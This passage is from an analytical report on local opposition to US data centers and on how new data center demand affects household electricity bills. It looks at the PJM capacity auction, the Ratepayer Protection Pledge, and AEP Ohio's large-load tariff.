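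Cancellations rose on every count. Bisnow's *'Playing Catch-Up'* notes that part of the increase reflects the larger number of proposals. It also cites Heatmap's finding that, as of January 2026, people were contesting 99 of 770 planned data centers, and that about 40 percent of projects facing sustained opposition are canceled.

The dollar values are much less reliable than the counts. Of the $18 billion in blocked projects that FedScoop cited, $14 billion was a single plan on the western edge of Phoenix. The developer, Tract, withdrew it in May 2024 and announced a similar project nearby three months later with the mayor's support. Data Center Watch treats a new site as a new project, so the $14 billion stayed in the total. It also counted DC Blox's $500 million as blocked after the company had returned with its smaller plan. Without those two projects, the total falls to about $3.3 billion.

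Some of the delays were modest. The Santa Clara project won approval after losing five months. But QTS later gave up the Digital Gateway altogether, and that was the largest project listed as delayed.

Announced project values also call for caution because they often reflect what a developer hopes to spend over many years, including on servers that a company could install somewhere else. Many announced projects would never have gone ahead even without opposition. By the end of 2025 the country's disclosed projects totaled 241 gigawatts, of which only a third were under active development, according to Wood Mackenzie figures published by the American Public Power Association. The 25 projects that Heatmap Pro counted as cancelled in 2025 would have used at least 4.7 gigawatts, or 2 percent of the disclosed total and about 6 percent of the capacity under active development.

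The trackers' totals are hard to reconcile. Industrial Info Resources listed 186 cancelled or stalled projects worth $97.7 billion, nearly four times as many projects as Data Center Watch found for 2025 but well under two-thirds of the value. Heatmap's *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (October 2026) argued that the cost to developers had been much higher than people realized. The totals can also be too low, because Data Center Watch's 2025 figure includes only projects with a published value, and no tracker can count projects that developers decided not to propose.

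Construction kept growing as opposition spread. Industrial Info Resources listed 2,441 data centers due to start construction between 2026 and 2028, worth $2.48 trillion, and in October 2026 it described construction starts as "still soaring". Lichtenberg wrote that companies saw a blocked permit as "a routing problem, not a stop sign". The credit-rating firm Moody's thought a shortage of memory chips was a more pressing limit on the companies. By then, opponents had changed where companies built and how long it took, but there is little sign that they had reduced the total amount of construction.

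### How rural the opposition was

Wright said the risk was growing "particularly across rural America", but many of the early fights were in or near cities. Nine of the 16 projects in the first Data Center Watch report were in Virginia, several of them in the suburbs of Washington and Richmond. Others were in Fort Worth and Santa Clara, or on the outskirts of Phoenix and Kansas City. A few were in the countryside, such as a 426-acre site in Culpeper County, Virginia, where opponents spoke of rural preservation.

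Polling also suggests that most opponents of data centers live outside rural areas. In the Gallup survey that Lichtenberg cites, 71 percent of Americans said they would oppose one in their community. About a fifth of Americans live in areas that the Census Bureau counts as rural. Even if every rural resident were opposed, more than 60 percent of everyone else would have to be opposed too for the total to reach 71 percent. Rural opponents may still feel more strongly or organize more often.

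"Growing" is the more accurate part of Wright's remark. By 2026 the disputes had reached places far from the old data center markets, such as Troup County, Georgia, and Tucker County, West Virginia. Rural areas tend to vote Republican, which made the issue awkward for the administration. The first Data Center Watch report found that 55 percent of the politicians who had publicly opposed a large project in their district were Republicans, but noted that most of these projects were in Republican states.

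### Ohio

Ohio, Kaptur's state, has 217 data centers and is among the top four states, with Texas, Virginia and Indiana, for the value of what the largest hyperscalers plan to build next. Egan's April 2026 article listed 33 Ohio projects that developers had cancelled or put on hold, one more than in Virginia. By June, more than 50 local governments in Ohio had moratoriums.

Ohio's legislature set up a Joint Data Center Committee that spring. At its second meeting, on June 1, seven lawmakers heard more than four hours of testimony from several dozen people, the youngest aged 12. Most were firmly against data centers. They talked about electricity, water, tax incentives that drained public money, and the nondisclosure agreements that companies had signed with local governments. Nikki Gerber, from rural Adams County, told the committee that there were "too many unanswered questions" (Donaldson,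 2026, *Water woes, NDAs highlights of latest Ohio data center hearing*). Adam Holmes, a Republican member of the committee, said that all of the testimony "resonates".

Some of his colleagues were more suspicious. The Friday before the hearing, a spokesperson for the Republican majority in the state Senate claimed that data centers were the target of "interests that want to make sure your data is stored in communist China". At the hearing, Senator Brian Chavez asked a witness whether anyone had paid him to testify. Austin Baurichter, an attorney who organizes for the campaign group Conserve Ohio, answered the broader accusation by saying, "We are not radicals backed by foreign interests." Chavez said afterward that several witnesses had made it clear nobody was funding them and that he took them at their word. Their statements don't settle who pays for the wider campaign, but no one had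 presented evidence for the accusation by the end of the hearing.

Lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spoke three days later. Liz Schwab of Google stressed the power of local governments, saying that if the company broke a local agreement, "they can shut us down". That is true, but a council can enforce only what it negotiated, and it may have negotiated without hearing from residents. The companies were split on nondisclosure agreements. Microsoft had promised to stop using them with local governments, while Craig Sundstrom of Amazon Web Services called them another "tool". Holmes said the agreements were causing much of the distrust and anxiety.

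Heidi Workman, a Republican, made almost the same argument as Wright had in April, telling the companies that they were doing "a terrible job actually selling your product". Schwab agreed that they were behind, and attributed some of the public's concerns to misinformation. Donaldson (2026), in *Questions left unanswered after big tech hearing on data centers in Ohio*, also reports that committee members still had unanswered questions when they adjourned, after hours of asking about taxes, electricity and water as well as messaging. This suggests that poor messaging was not the companies' only problem.

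House Speaker Matt Huffman wanted some kind of data center legislation, but the committee's chairs saw their job mainly as finding facts. Lawmakers also planned to recess from mid-June until after the November election.

Conserve Ohio was campaigning for an amendment to the state constitution that would ban new data centers using more than 25 megawatts, roughly the demand of 20,000 homes. Almost any data center built for AI would exceed that limit. The Ohio Ballot Board had approved the wording by April, and supporters then needed more than 400,000 signatures to put the amendment before voters in November. The group was still trying to get it onto the ballot at the time of the June 1 hearing. Donaldson's reports end before the outcome, and Data Center Watch's September summary of ballot measures doesn't mention the Ohio amendment by name.

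Opposition in Ohio extended to cities as well. By late September, Cleveland's city council had approved a temporary pause on new standalone data centers. That month, Heatmap's *These 5 States Are Primed for a Data Center Pause* (2026) included Ohio among the states where a halt might come next.

### Moratoriums elsewhere

A moratorium lets a township stop taking applications for six months or a year while it writes rules on noise, water and distance from homes. During 2026 many places adopted one before anyone had proposed a project. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) lists several of them. Santa Fe County, New Mexico, paused construction for 18 months. Harpersville, Alabama, adopted a six-month moratorium after developers approached neighboring towns. Independence County, Arkansas, went further and ruled out data centers through 2031, citing its limited water supply.

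After Google proposed a $2 billion data center in neighboring Hermantown, Minnesota, the city council of Superior, Wisconsin, imposed a one-year moratorium in June in case a developer looked there next. Among larger places, Seattle enacted a one-year pause that affected several proposed projects, as Techstrong IT reported, and Prince George's County, Maryland, next to Washington, D.C., stopped data center development completely.

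States had more trouble halting construction. Maine's legislature passed a bill to halt new data centers over 20 megawatts until late 2027, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it. On July 14, New York became the first state to order a pause on building large data centers, for up to a year, according to S&P Global. By then, lawmakers in 14 other states had considered bills to ban or delay construction. Six of those bills had failed, in addition to the one Mills vetoed. In Texas, Republican Governor Greg Abbott ordered a pause in new grid connections and an audit of projects but did not stop construction. By September, 17 ballot measures on data centers had advanced around the country, on subjects from zoning to noise limits.

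Developers can respond to any of these measures by building elsewhere. After New York's halt, for example, they can look at Pennsylvania. In December 2025, more than 230 environmental groups requested a national moratorium, which Senator Sanders and Representative Ocasio-Cortez put into a bill. It would leave developers no alternative site within the United States, and it is the only kind of measure certain to reduce how much they build in the country. Senator Fetterman's "China First" objection is about that reduction, since a halt in the United States would not bind China. The objection is much weaker against a county board that wants to protect its wells.

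## Whether data centers raise household electricity bills

Lawmakers who questioned Wright in April talked more about electricity bills than about farmland and wells. At the April 16 hearing, Kathy Castor of Florida, the energy subcommittee's senior Democrat, told him that household bills had risen by as much as 13 percent. Frank Pallone of New Jersey complained that electricity prices were rising twice as fast as inflation and that utilities had asked for $31 billion in rate increases in 2025. Republicans didn't dispute the trend. According to Kountoupes Denham Carr & Reid, Latta said the average utility bill rose 11 percent in 2025, after rising 29 percent over the previous four years. Together, those increases come to about 43 percent over five years.

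The parties disagreed about the cause. Wright blamed wind, solar and battery subsidies, while Democrats blamed him for cancelling clean energy projects and keeping old coal plants open. Jennifer McClellan, a Democrat whose Virginia district has many data centers, asked whether reducing their effect on local grids would make prices more stable, and Wright agreed that it would.

After the Energy Department approved a $26.5 billion loan to Southern Company, which owns Georgia's main utility, and to its partners, Wright predicted that the extra power would support new data centers, among other things, and lead to lower prices. By July he went further, arguing that data centers themselves would make electricity cheaper. In *Energy Secretary Wright Says Data Centers Will Bring Power Prices Down*, Kyrylenko (2026), writing for a conservative magazine, agreed with him about green energy policies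 but called this claim "bewildering". There is a respectable economic argument for it, though, which starts from what a household pays for.

### The parts of a bill

Most of an electricity bill covers four things, and a large new customer affects each of them differently.

- Energy is the electricity itself. In a wholesale market, the grid operator runs the cheapest plants first, and the most expensive plant it needs in a given hour sets the price for all of them. A data center that runs day and night adds to demand in every hour, so it tends to push this price up.
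- Capacity is a payment to power plants for being available when demand peaks. Some regions set the price in an auction. Elsewhere the utility usually owns the plants, and customers pay for them through rates that a state commission approves.
- Transmission is the high-voltage network. A new customer helps pay for the existing lines but may also need new ones.
- Distribution is the local poles, wires and transformers. The largest data centers usually connect directly to high-voltage lines, so they add little to this cost and also pay little toward it.

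The best public figures on the first three come from PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid and wholesale market for 67 million people in Washington, DC, and all or parts of 13 states, including Ohio. Monitoring Analytics, an independent firm, monitors PJM's markets and publishes wholesale power costs. The table converts figures from the January and July editions of its *Market Monitor Report* (2026) to cents per kilowatt-hour. It leaves out distribution, which local utilities charge for separately.

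| Wholesale cost in PJM, cents per kWh | 2024 | 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 3.26 | 4.93 | 7.27 |
| Capacity | 0.36 | 1.31 | 1.96 |
| Transmission | 1.77 | 1.85 | 1.99 |
| Other | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Total | 5.55 | 8.27 | 11.45 |

In the first half of 2026, the total was 50 percent higher than in the same months of 2025. Energy accounted for about 60 percent of that increase and capacity for about a third. Most of the energy increase came in January, when Winter Storm Fern hit and energy cost 15.5 cents per kilowatt-hour, and in February, when it cost 8.2 cents. From March to June, except in May, energy cost about the same as a year earlier. The weather was probably the main cause of the winter spike, though data centers may have made it worse by adding to demand. A cold month can't explain the rise in capacity costs, which came from auctions held well in advance.

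### When a new customer makes power cheaper for everyone

A grid costs nearly the same to run whether or not customers use it fully. If a new customer uses spare capacity, more customers share that cost and each pays less.

As a made-up example, suppose a network costs $1 billion a year and delivers 50 billion kilowatt-hours, so customers pay 2 cents per kilowatt-hour. Data centers then add 10 billion kilowatt-hours of demand.

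- If serving them costs an extra $100 million a year, the network costs $1,100 million and delivers 60 terawatt-hours, so everyone's charge falls to 1.83 cents.
- If serving them costs an extra $400 million, the charge rises to 2.33 cents.
- The break-even point is $200 million, which is 10 terawatt-hours at the old price of 2 cents.

The average charge generally falls when new demand costs less per kilowatt-hour to serve than the existing average, and rises when it costs more. Wright's claim therefore assumes that data centers will mostly cost less than that average to serve. This was a reasonable assumption when many grids had spare plants and lines, but it becomes less reasonable as that capacity is used up.

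PJM delivered 26.7 terawatt-hours more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, and transmission cost $1.12 billion more. That is 4.2 cents for each additional kilowatt-hour, well above the 2024 average of 1.77 cents, so the average charge rose. Growing demand was not enough to bring the charge down, but data centers didn't necessarily raise it, because utilities would have spent some of the money anyway, for instance on replacing old lines.

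Some of the spending was clearly for data centers. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, found that between 2022 and 2024, utilities in seven PJM states had started more than 150 local transmission projects to serve data centers. Energy Central reported that utilities approved about $4.4 billion of projects in one year, nearly half of it in Virginia.

Households and data centers may pay different charges, because a state commission decides how to divide a utility's costs. Theodore Kury, who studies electricity regulation at the University of Florida, describes the process in *It may be almost impossible to make data centers pay* (2026). The commission first works out what the utility spends, then divides each cost among households, businesses and industry, and finally sets prices to recover each group's share. If a data center needs a 50-yard line to the nearest substation,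 it should obviously pay for the line. If the utility also has to enlarge the substation, all customers will probably share that cost, because the substation is part of the grid that everyone uses.

If the data centers in the example paid the full $400 million, everyone else's charge would stay at 2 cents. If they paid more, other customers would save money. States and companies have tried to arrange this through large-load tariffs, which are special prices for very large users, and through the Ratepayer Protection Pledge.

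Kury describes two ways households can still end up paying more. Commissions often divide some costs among customer groups by how much electricity each uses when total demand peaks. A data center that can predict the peak and cut its consumption may avoid those costs entirely, as cryptocurrency miners have done in Texas. Households may also have nobody to answer the experts that data centers can hire to argue their side. Most states have an official consumer advocate, but many advocates represent all customers and can't argue for moving costs from one group to another.

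The other danger is that a utility builds for a data center that never opens. In the example, customers would then have to cover $1.4 billion spread over only the original 50 terawatt-hours, and the charge would rise to 2.8 cents per kilowatt-hour. This is worse for households than a data center that is expensive to serve but gets built.

### How PJM's capacity auction works

PJM forecasts the highest demand in a future year, which runs from June to May, and adds a safety margin. It then holds an auction to secure enough capacity. Power plant owners offer a price for being available, and PJM accepts the cheapest offers first until it has roughly what it needs. Every plant it accepts receives the same clearing price, including plants that offered to accept much less.

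In its latest auction, with results released on July 14, 2026, PJM bought 138,318 megawatts of capacity at $325 per megawatt per day, or $16.4 billion over a year. At that volume, each $10 increase in the clearing price adds about $500 million a year. If one new 1,000-megawatt data center raised the price by $10, it would pay for its own capacity, but other customers would together pay about $500 million more a year for power plants they were already relying on.

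The fixed-cost argument works for the network example because more customers share the same cost, but it fails in the auction because a new customer can raise the price of everything the others buy. The effect is small when there are plenty of spare plants and very large when there are hardly any.

The table gives prices and totals from PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026). The last column is the market monitor's estimate of how much data centers added, including both those already running and those in the forecast.

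| Delivery year (June–May) | Price per megawatt per day | Total | Added by data centers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018/19 | $164.77 | $10.9 billion | No estimate |
| 2019/20 | $100.00 | $7.0 billion | No estimate |
| 2020/21 | $76.53 | $7.0 billion | No estimate |
| 2021/22 | $140.00 | $9.3 billion | No estimate |
| 2022/23 | $50.00 | $3.9 billion | No estimate |
| 2023/24 | $34.13 | $2.2 billion | No estimate |
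| 2024/25 | $28.92 | $2.2 billion | No estimate |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion | $9.3 billion (63%) |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | $16.1 billion | $7.3 billion (45%) |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | $16.4 billion | $6.5 billion (40%) |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | $16.4 billion | $6.3 billion (38%) |

Capacity was unusually cheap just before the price jumped more than ninefold, so part of the increase was a return to earlier levels. But the latest total is still 50% higher than the total for 2018/19.

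Data centers' share of the cost, shown in the last column, fell largely because the governors of the PJM states and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission had agreed to a price cap, which held down the last three results. But the data center demand in PJM's forecasts grew from 7,927 megawatts in the first of those four auctions to 21,470 in the latest. When PJM reran the latest auction without the cap, most of the region cleared at $554.72 and the total came to $29.7 billion.

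High prices are supposed to bring in new power plants, but so far they have brought in very few, and households are paying those prices years before they can expect much new supply. The latest auction secured only 525 megawatts from new plants and upgrades to existing ones, and it fell 6,831 megawatts short of PJM's reliability target (PJM, 2026). It was the second shortfall in a row, and PJM had never had one across its whole region before. PJM blamed the first on a surge in data center demand and delays in global supply chains. The State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJMs Capacity Market* (2026) cites obstacles outside the market that slow construction, as well as investors who are wary because they don't know how much data center demand will materialize or how PJM will change its rules.

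### What the market monitor's estimate means

The monitor compares what the auction cost with what it would have cost without data centers in the demand forecast. By that method, data centers added $29.4 billion over four auctions, or 46 percent of the total. Joseph Bowring, who runs the monitoring firm, told Industrial Info Resources that the data centers weren't paying this themselves and that it was "a cost being imposed on all customers".

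That is mostly right, but data centers are customers too. Those in the latest forecast make up roughly an eighth of expected peak demand. If developers build all of them, the data centers would pay about $2 billion of the $16.4 billion, and other customers' extra cost would be closer to $4 billion than $6.3 billion. If developers don't build them, everyone else pays the whole amount. This is a serious possibility because most of the cost comes from forecast demand. Utility Dive reported that in the auction for 2027/28, about $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion was for data centers that did not exist yet.

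The auction totals also overstate what customers pay, as PJM points out. Some utilities own power plants or have long-term contracts, which protect their customers from the auction price.

Kury's article widely circulated a $23 billion figure. He wrote that expected demand from data centers was a primary reason for customer price increases of that size, lasting until at least the end of 2028. Fortune republished the article on July 14 under a stronger headline, *Data centers have already hiked electricity prices on the public*, which also included the figure.

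The number comes from the market monitor's report of January 5, 2026. It is the sum of the estimates for the three auctions from 2025/26 to 2027/28, and equals 49 percent of their $47.2 billion cost. Bloomberg's *Data Centers Added $6.5 Billion to Big US Grid's Power Cost* (2026) gives the same share. Those auctions set charges from June 2025 to May 2028, so Kury's end date is about seven months late. Fortune's "already" is a bigger mistake, because by mid-July 2026 customers had paid for only the first year and about six weeks of the second, or roughly $10 billion. The total was also out of date the day the headline appeared, because PJM published its next auction results that day.

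Monitoring Analytics calculated that data centers added $11.11 per megawatt-hour to the wholesale price of electricity through the capacity market in the first half of 2026. That is 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour, or 9.7 percent of the total wholesale price. A typical home uses around 900 kilowatt-hours a month, so it would pay about $10 more each month if its utility passed the cost on evenly. The firm's published estimate covers only capacity costs, but Bowring told Utility Dive that data centers had also raised energy and transmission costs.

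Ten dollars a month is enough to annoy people, but it can't explain Kaptur's complaint that prices in her part of Ohio had doubled. In *Don't Blame Data Centers for PJM's Failures*, Klymova (2026) reports that Maryland's average residential rate rose from 14.46 cents in 2022 to 18.30 cents in February 2025 and 20.08 cents a year later. About two-thirds of that increase came before June 2025, when prices from the first expensive capacity auction took effect. Data centers' effect on capacity prices could account for more than half of the later increase, but only about a fifth of the total since 2022.

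### Other explanations for PJM's prices

Klymova, writing for an advocacy group, blames supply constraints in PJM more than data centers. In *$12B of US ratepayers' money wasted on a modeling mistake*, Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) blame PJM's methods. They work for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on the AI industry, and spent six months reconstructing the model PJM uses to decide how much capacity to buy. They estimate that errors in the model cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027, and argue that the auction's design was the main reason bills in the region rose by about 20 percent.

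PJM changed how it rates the reliability of power plants, beginning with the auction for 2025/26, and acknowledges that this is part of the reason the amount of capacity on offer fell. Old coal plants have also been closing.

These explanations don't rule out the monitor's. When supply is barely adequate, removing any one cause, whether data centers, the closure of old plants or PJM's modeling errors, would lower the price a lot. The separate estimates can therefore easily add up to more than the whole increase. The monitor accepts that supply would have tightened eventually without data centers, but thinks it would have happened slowly enough for the market to adjust, according to RTO Insider. The monitor's account seems to explain the timing of the price jump best, because demand growth of this size is new, while plant closures and bad forecasts are old problems.

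### The Lawrence Berkeley findings

One of the Energy Department's own laboratories has produced evidence that favors Wright. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consulting firm Brattle studied how retail electricity prices changed in each state between 2019 and 2024. Using regression, a statistical method that estimates the separate effects of several factors, they found that growth in demand tended to reduce average prices. They attributed this to states with growing demand spreading the fixed costs of their grids over more sales.

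The study is good evidence that growth doesn't have to make electricity more expensive. It is much weaker evidence of what data centers are doing to bills now, because its period ended before June 2025, when customers began paying for PJM's expensive capacity. Capacity in PJM was getting cheaper during most of the years the study covers. In the last three of those years, Dominion, the utility that serves most of Virginia's data centers, was supplying its own capacity outside the auction.

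Comparing states also doesn't clearly separate cause from effect. Companies prefer to build where power is cheap and likely to stay cheap, so data center growth and low prices would go together to some extent even if growth did nothing to lower prices. Average prices can also mislead, because large users pay less per kilowatt-hour than households. A state's average price can therefore fall when it adds data centers, even if household rates stay the same.

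The finding may still apply to states with spare power plants and lines, but it does not hold in PJM for 2025 and 2026. Demand there grew by 3.4 percent in 2025 and by 2.5 percent in the first half of 2026, and wholesale power became about 50 percent more expensive in each period. Winter weather and fuel explain some of that increase. But prices in the capacity market, where the monitor has isolated the effect of data centers, moved in the opposite direction from what the study's finding implies.

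### The causes that Wright and his critics named

Latta told the April 16 hearing that recent Lawrence Berkeley reports confirmed that "far-left policies" were driving up prices. The study partly supports him. It found that requirements to buy renewable power and generous payments to owners of rooftop solar panels had raised prices in some states, but it did not find the same for wind and solar farms built without such requirements. Latta also left out the finding about demand growth, which would have helped Wright more.

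Wright attributed higher bills to subsidies. Federal tax credits for wind, solar and batteries are paid for from the federal budget rather than through electricity bills, so any effect on bills has to be indirect. For instance, subsidized wind farms could drive coal and gas plants out of business and leave too few plants to meet demand on a cold, still evening. The closures in PJM make this plausible as one cause of tight supply. But wind and solar produced only 8 percent of the region's electricity in the first part of 2026, according to Utility Dive (2026), so they are unlikely to be the main cause of a ninefold jump in capacity prices. Castor argued the opposite, that Republicans had raised bills by ending the tax credits. That could well be true in later years, because fewer new plants would mean tighter supply, but it can't explain increases that came before the credits ended.

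Democrats had a stronger case on the coal plants that Wright had ordered to stay open. Diana DeGette of Colorado told him that keeping the Comanche plant running for a year would cost between $85 million and $150 million. Pallone cited a report that three of the plants under orders had produced no power. Wright replied, as he had the day before, that blackouts would cost far more. The orders can matter a good deal to one utility's customers, but they are a minor cause of higher bills nationally. Even the higher estimate for Comanche is less than 3 percent of the cost that the monitor attributes to data centers in PJM's latest auction.

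Fuel matters more, because gas plants provide 46 percent of PJM's capacity and often set the price of energy, the largest part of the wholesale cost. Pallone said natural gas was up 12 percent since Trump took office. The war with Iran explains very little of the rise in electricity prices, despite its effect on gasoline. Oil provides only about 2 percent of PJM's capacity, and the price of energy there had already risen 51 percent in 2025, before the war began.

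### Where Wright's claim holds

Wright is most likely to be right where a grid has spare capacity and the new data center pays at least what it costs to serve. It also helps if the data center can cut its demand at peak times and has signed a contract long enough to pay for whatever the utility builds. Other customers could then pay less than they would have without the data center.

Georgia, where he predicted lower prices, meets some of those conditions. Its main utility owns power plants and recovers their cost through regulated rates, so a new data center does not automatically raise the price of power from every existing plant. A low-interest federal loan also reduces what customers pay. But the utility is borrowing to build a lot of new generation, which customers will be paying for over decades. If the expected data centers don't come, Georgia's households will be like the customers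 paying 2.8 cents in the example. Georgia, Idaho and Louisiana are also the only states without a consumer advocate's office to argue about rates.

The claim that data centers lower bills does not hold for now in Ohio and the rest of PJM. Supply is short, new plants are slow to arrive, and the extra demand sets the price that every customer pays. PJM has already fixed most capacity charges at or near the cap through May 2029, so data centers can't lower that part of the bill before then, regardless of construction. Bowring wants to move data centers into a separate auction, where they would pay for their own capacity under 15-year contracts. He thinks the companies cannot keep their pledge to protect other customers under PJM's current rules.

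PJM planned to hold its next capacity auction, for the year beginning in June 2029, in December 2026. State ratepayer advocates and the market monitor asked PJM to delay it until data centers were removed from the forecast, warning that customers could otherwise face billions in unnecessary costs, according to *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction until data centers cut from forecast* (Howland, 2026).

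## What technology companies promised to pay for

Wright answered Kaptur in April by pointing to a planned data center on old industrial land at Portsmouth, Ohio, and to the Ratepayer Protection Pledge. He may have oversold the pledge, which is voluntary and contains no promise of upfront payments to communities. In the memo by Kountoupes Denham Carr & Reid, he says it "forces" developers to bring money to communities up front and to sign agreements that stop power prices from rising. The memo's wording is unreliable, so "forces" may not be his word.

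President Trump announced the pledge in his State of the Union address on February 24, 2026, and the companies signed it at the White House on March 4. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances Energy Affordability with the Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026) lists the first seven signers as Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. Trump also issued a proclamation that day, published in the Federal Register as *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026). It describes the companies as making a "guarantee" that data centers will not raise household electricity costs, but also has them "voluntarily negotiate" the rates they will pay. The proclamation makes the pledge national policy but sets no penalty for breaking it.

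### The five promises

The White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026) has five clauses. None names an enforcer, so the table's last column lists whoever already has some power over each clause's subject.

| Subject | What the company promises | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| New power supply | To build, bring or buy enough new generation for its new demand, and pay the full cost | State utility commissions; federal regulators in wholesale markets |
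| Lines and substations | To pay for all new delivery upgrades its data centers need, including "adequate" network upgrades | Federal regulators for transmission; state commissions for local lines |
| Unused power | To negotiate separate rates with utilities and states, and pay them whether or not it uses the electricity | State commissions, once they approve a rate |
| Local jobs | To hire locally and set up training programs | Local governments, if they write it into an agreement |
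| Emergencies | To work with grid operators and offer its backup generators "whenever possible" when power is scarce | Grid operators, if the company signs a contract |

The promise of new supply matters most for capacity costs. If a data center adds 500 megawatts of demand and its owner also adds 500 megawatts of dependable supply, the auction price should stay about where it was. But the pledge doesn't define "new". *White House and Leading AI Companies Commit to Ratepayer Protection*, an analysis by the law firm Perkins Coie, suggests that a company could arguably count a restarted nuclear reactor as new, or an existing contract with a plant already under construction. If that plant would have opened anyway, the contract adds nothing to the region's supply.

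The pledge has no deadlines either. Power plants take years to build, so a company could pay for one that opens in 2031 and still raise capacity prices for everyone else until then.

The companies promised to pay more for lines and substations than utilities normally ask them to. In Kury's example of the enlarged substation, a company that kept its promise would pay the whole cost. The word "adequate" is vague enough to allow disputes over upgrades farther away.

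Paying for unused power would protect households from the worst case, in which a utility builds for a data center that never opens. This promise is also the easiest to make binding, because a company must pay a rate that a state commission has approved.

The promises on jobs and emergencies are much looser and don't specify a number of workers, a sum of money or an amount of backup power. The pledge also leaves out water, noise, farmland and nondisclosure agreements, which made up a large part of residents' complaints at hearings. Nor does it cover indirect costs. Perkins Coie notes that data centers compete with other buyers for natural gas, copper and gas turbines, and no company promised to cover the increase if those prices rise.

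### The argument over a voluntary pledge

On the day of the signing, Trevor Higgins of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, called the pledge "vague and largely meaningless". In *Trump’s Voluntary ‘Pledge’ From Big Tech Offers No Real Protection*, he argued that companies could opt out or hide the true effects of their projects unless the government required all data centers to pay their share. He also said the administration was blocking the fastest and cleanest new power, which would push data centers toward expensive coal and gas. Experts cited by the University of Pennsylvania's Kleinman Center for Energy Policy were also skeptical because the commitments are voluntary.

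The companies' defense is that they were already paying. CEBA's *A Pledge for Power*, from an association of corporate energy buyers, welcomed the pledge but pointed out that these companies had contributed to the cost of the grid for years. Inside Climate News reported that some had announced plans to supply their own power, or were already doing so, before they signed. This is a fair defense, but if the companies were already doing what they promised, signing the pledge changed little.

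The White House addresses the doubts about enforcement in *Data centers pay their way. Ratepayers pay theirs*, on the pledge's website. It acknowledges the objection from The Wall Street Journal and others that state regulators, electricity buyers and electricity sellers determine power prices, but says every one of those groups has since made a commitment.

Governors signed, but state utility commissions set household rates. In several of these states, including Georgia and Louisiana, voters elect the commissioners, so a governor can't simply tell them what to do.

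### A binding version in Ohio

Ohio had a stricter version of one of the five promises before the pledge existed. AEP Ohio, the state's largest electric utility, had run out of transmission capacity to bring more power into the Columbus area and had stopped signing contracts with new data centers there. In May 2024, it asked the state for a large-load tariff.

Two camps then filed rival settlements. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and the Data Center Coalition backed one, along with several energy companies and a manufacturers' group. AEP Ohio, the commission's staff, the state's consumer advocate, Walmart and others backed the second. The Public Utilities Commission of Ohio, or PUCO (2025), adopted the second in July 2025, saying it would protect other customers from the cost of investments that data centers might leave underused. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which signed the pledge eight months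 later, had backed the other settlement when the commission was setting binding terms.

AEP Ohio's *Data Center Tariff* applies to new data centers of 25 megawatts or more. Each customer reserves capacity by contract and has to pay for a minimum share of it. For reservations above 75 megawatts, the minimum is 57.5 megawatts plus everything reserved beyond 75, up to 85 percent of the total.

Suppose a data center reserves 100 megawatts and has never used more than 40. Its minimum is 57.5 plus 25, so it pays for 82.5 megawatts. A separate minimum, 85 percent of the customer's highest use in the previous 11 months, comes to no more than 34 megawatts in this example. The 85 percent ceiling takes effect only for contracts above about 117 megawatts. Smaller customers get easier terms, and one that reserves 50 megawatts pays for at least 36.25, or 72.5 percent.

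AEP Ohio's earlier tariff set the minimum at 65 percent, according to the law firm Vorys. The new tariff therefore makes the 100-megawatt customer pay for another 17.5 megawatts that it reserved but didn't use. Other customers may still have to cover part of the cost of the last 17.5 megawatts.

The other terms make it expensive to walk away:

- The contract lasts eight years after a start-up period of up to four years, during which the reserved amount can rise in steps from 50 percent.
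- A customer can leave early only after the fifth full year, and only by paying three more years of minimum charges.
- Unless it has a strong credit rating and plenty of cash, it must put up collateral or a guarantee worth half of its minimum charges for the whole contract.
- If it cancels before the connection is ready, or delays by more than a year, it repays everything the utility spent on building it.

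These terms seem to have discouraged speculative projects. In May 2024, AEP Ohio had inquiries for 30 gigawatts, according to a headline cited in the Buckeye Institute's *Undermining Ohio's Competitive Edge* (2026). By the September 2025 deadline, developers had paid for formal studies of 36 sites totaling 13 gigawatts, according to a letter from AEP Ohio (2025) to its customers. That is a drop of more than half, though the two figures don't cover exactly the same projects.

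The Buckeye Institute, a free-market think tank, urged the Ohio Supreme Court to reverse the tariff, which it thinks treats promising customers "as liabilities, not opportunities". Manufacturers objected to the cost. An expert witness for the Ohio Manufacturers' Association testified that the tariff could "create several billion dollars in new costs to customers", according to the association's *AEP Hits Record Earnings, Data Center Tariff Positions AEP for Even More* (2025). The association also complained that the minimum charges were raising AEP's revenue. The charges are meant to do that, but other customers benefit only if the commission uses the revenue to hold down their rates.

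The tariff has gaps even if it works as intended. Data centers that already had service or a contract are exempt for now, although AEP Ohio's pending rate case could change that. More importantly, AEP Ohio owns no power plants, so the minimum charges pay for wires and substations. When a data center signs up, AEP Ohio adds the new demand to the forecast it sends to PJM, and higher forecasts raise capacity prices. A contract can protect Columbus households from paying for an idle substation and still raise capacity costs for customers across PJM.

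AEP Ohio's study also found that the utility could not reliably serve any of the 36 sites until about the end of 2031, after a major regional upgrade, which it assumed would be a proposed high-voltage line from Indiana to central Ohio. The agreement that makes data centers repay the cost of their local connections if they cancel doesn't cover the regional line, and PJM usually spreads the cost of such lines among many utilities' customers. Whether technology companies pay for the line would be a good test of their promise to pay for network upgrades.

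### What federal regulators decided

Several months before the pledge, on October 23, 2025, Wright directed the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) to consider rules for connecting large users to the transmission system in a "timely and orderly" way. FERC is an independent agency, so an energy secretary can propose a rule but can't make the commission adopt it.

FERC had not settled on any rules by the time Wright met Kaptur. The next day, FERC agreed in its *Order Regarding Intent to Act* (2026) that reform was urgently needed. On June 18, the commission told regional grid operators to write their own policies for connecting data centers faster. It did not adopt the national rule that the Energy Department wanted, according to Goldberg's *FERC Orders Revisions Of Data Center Grid Access Policies* (2026).

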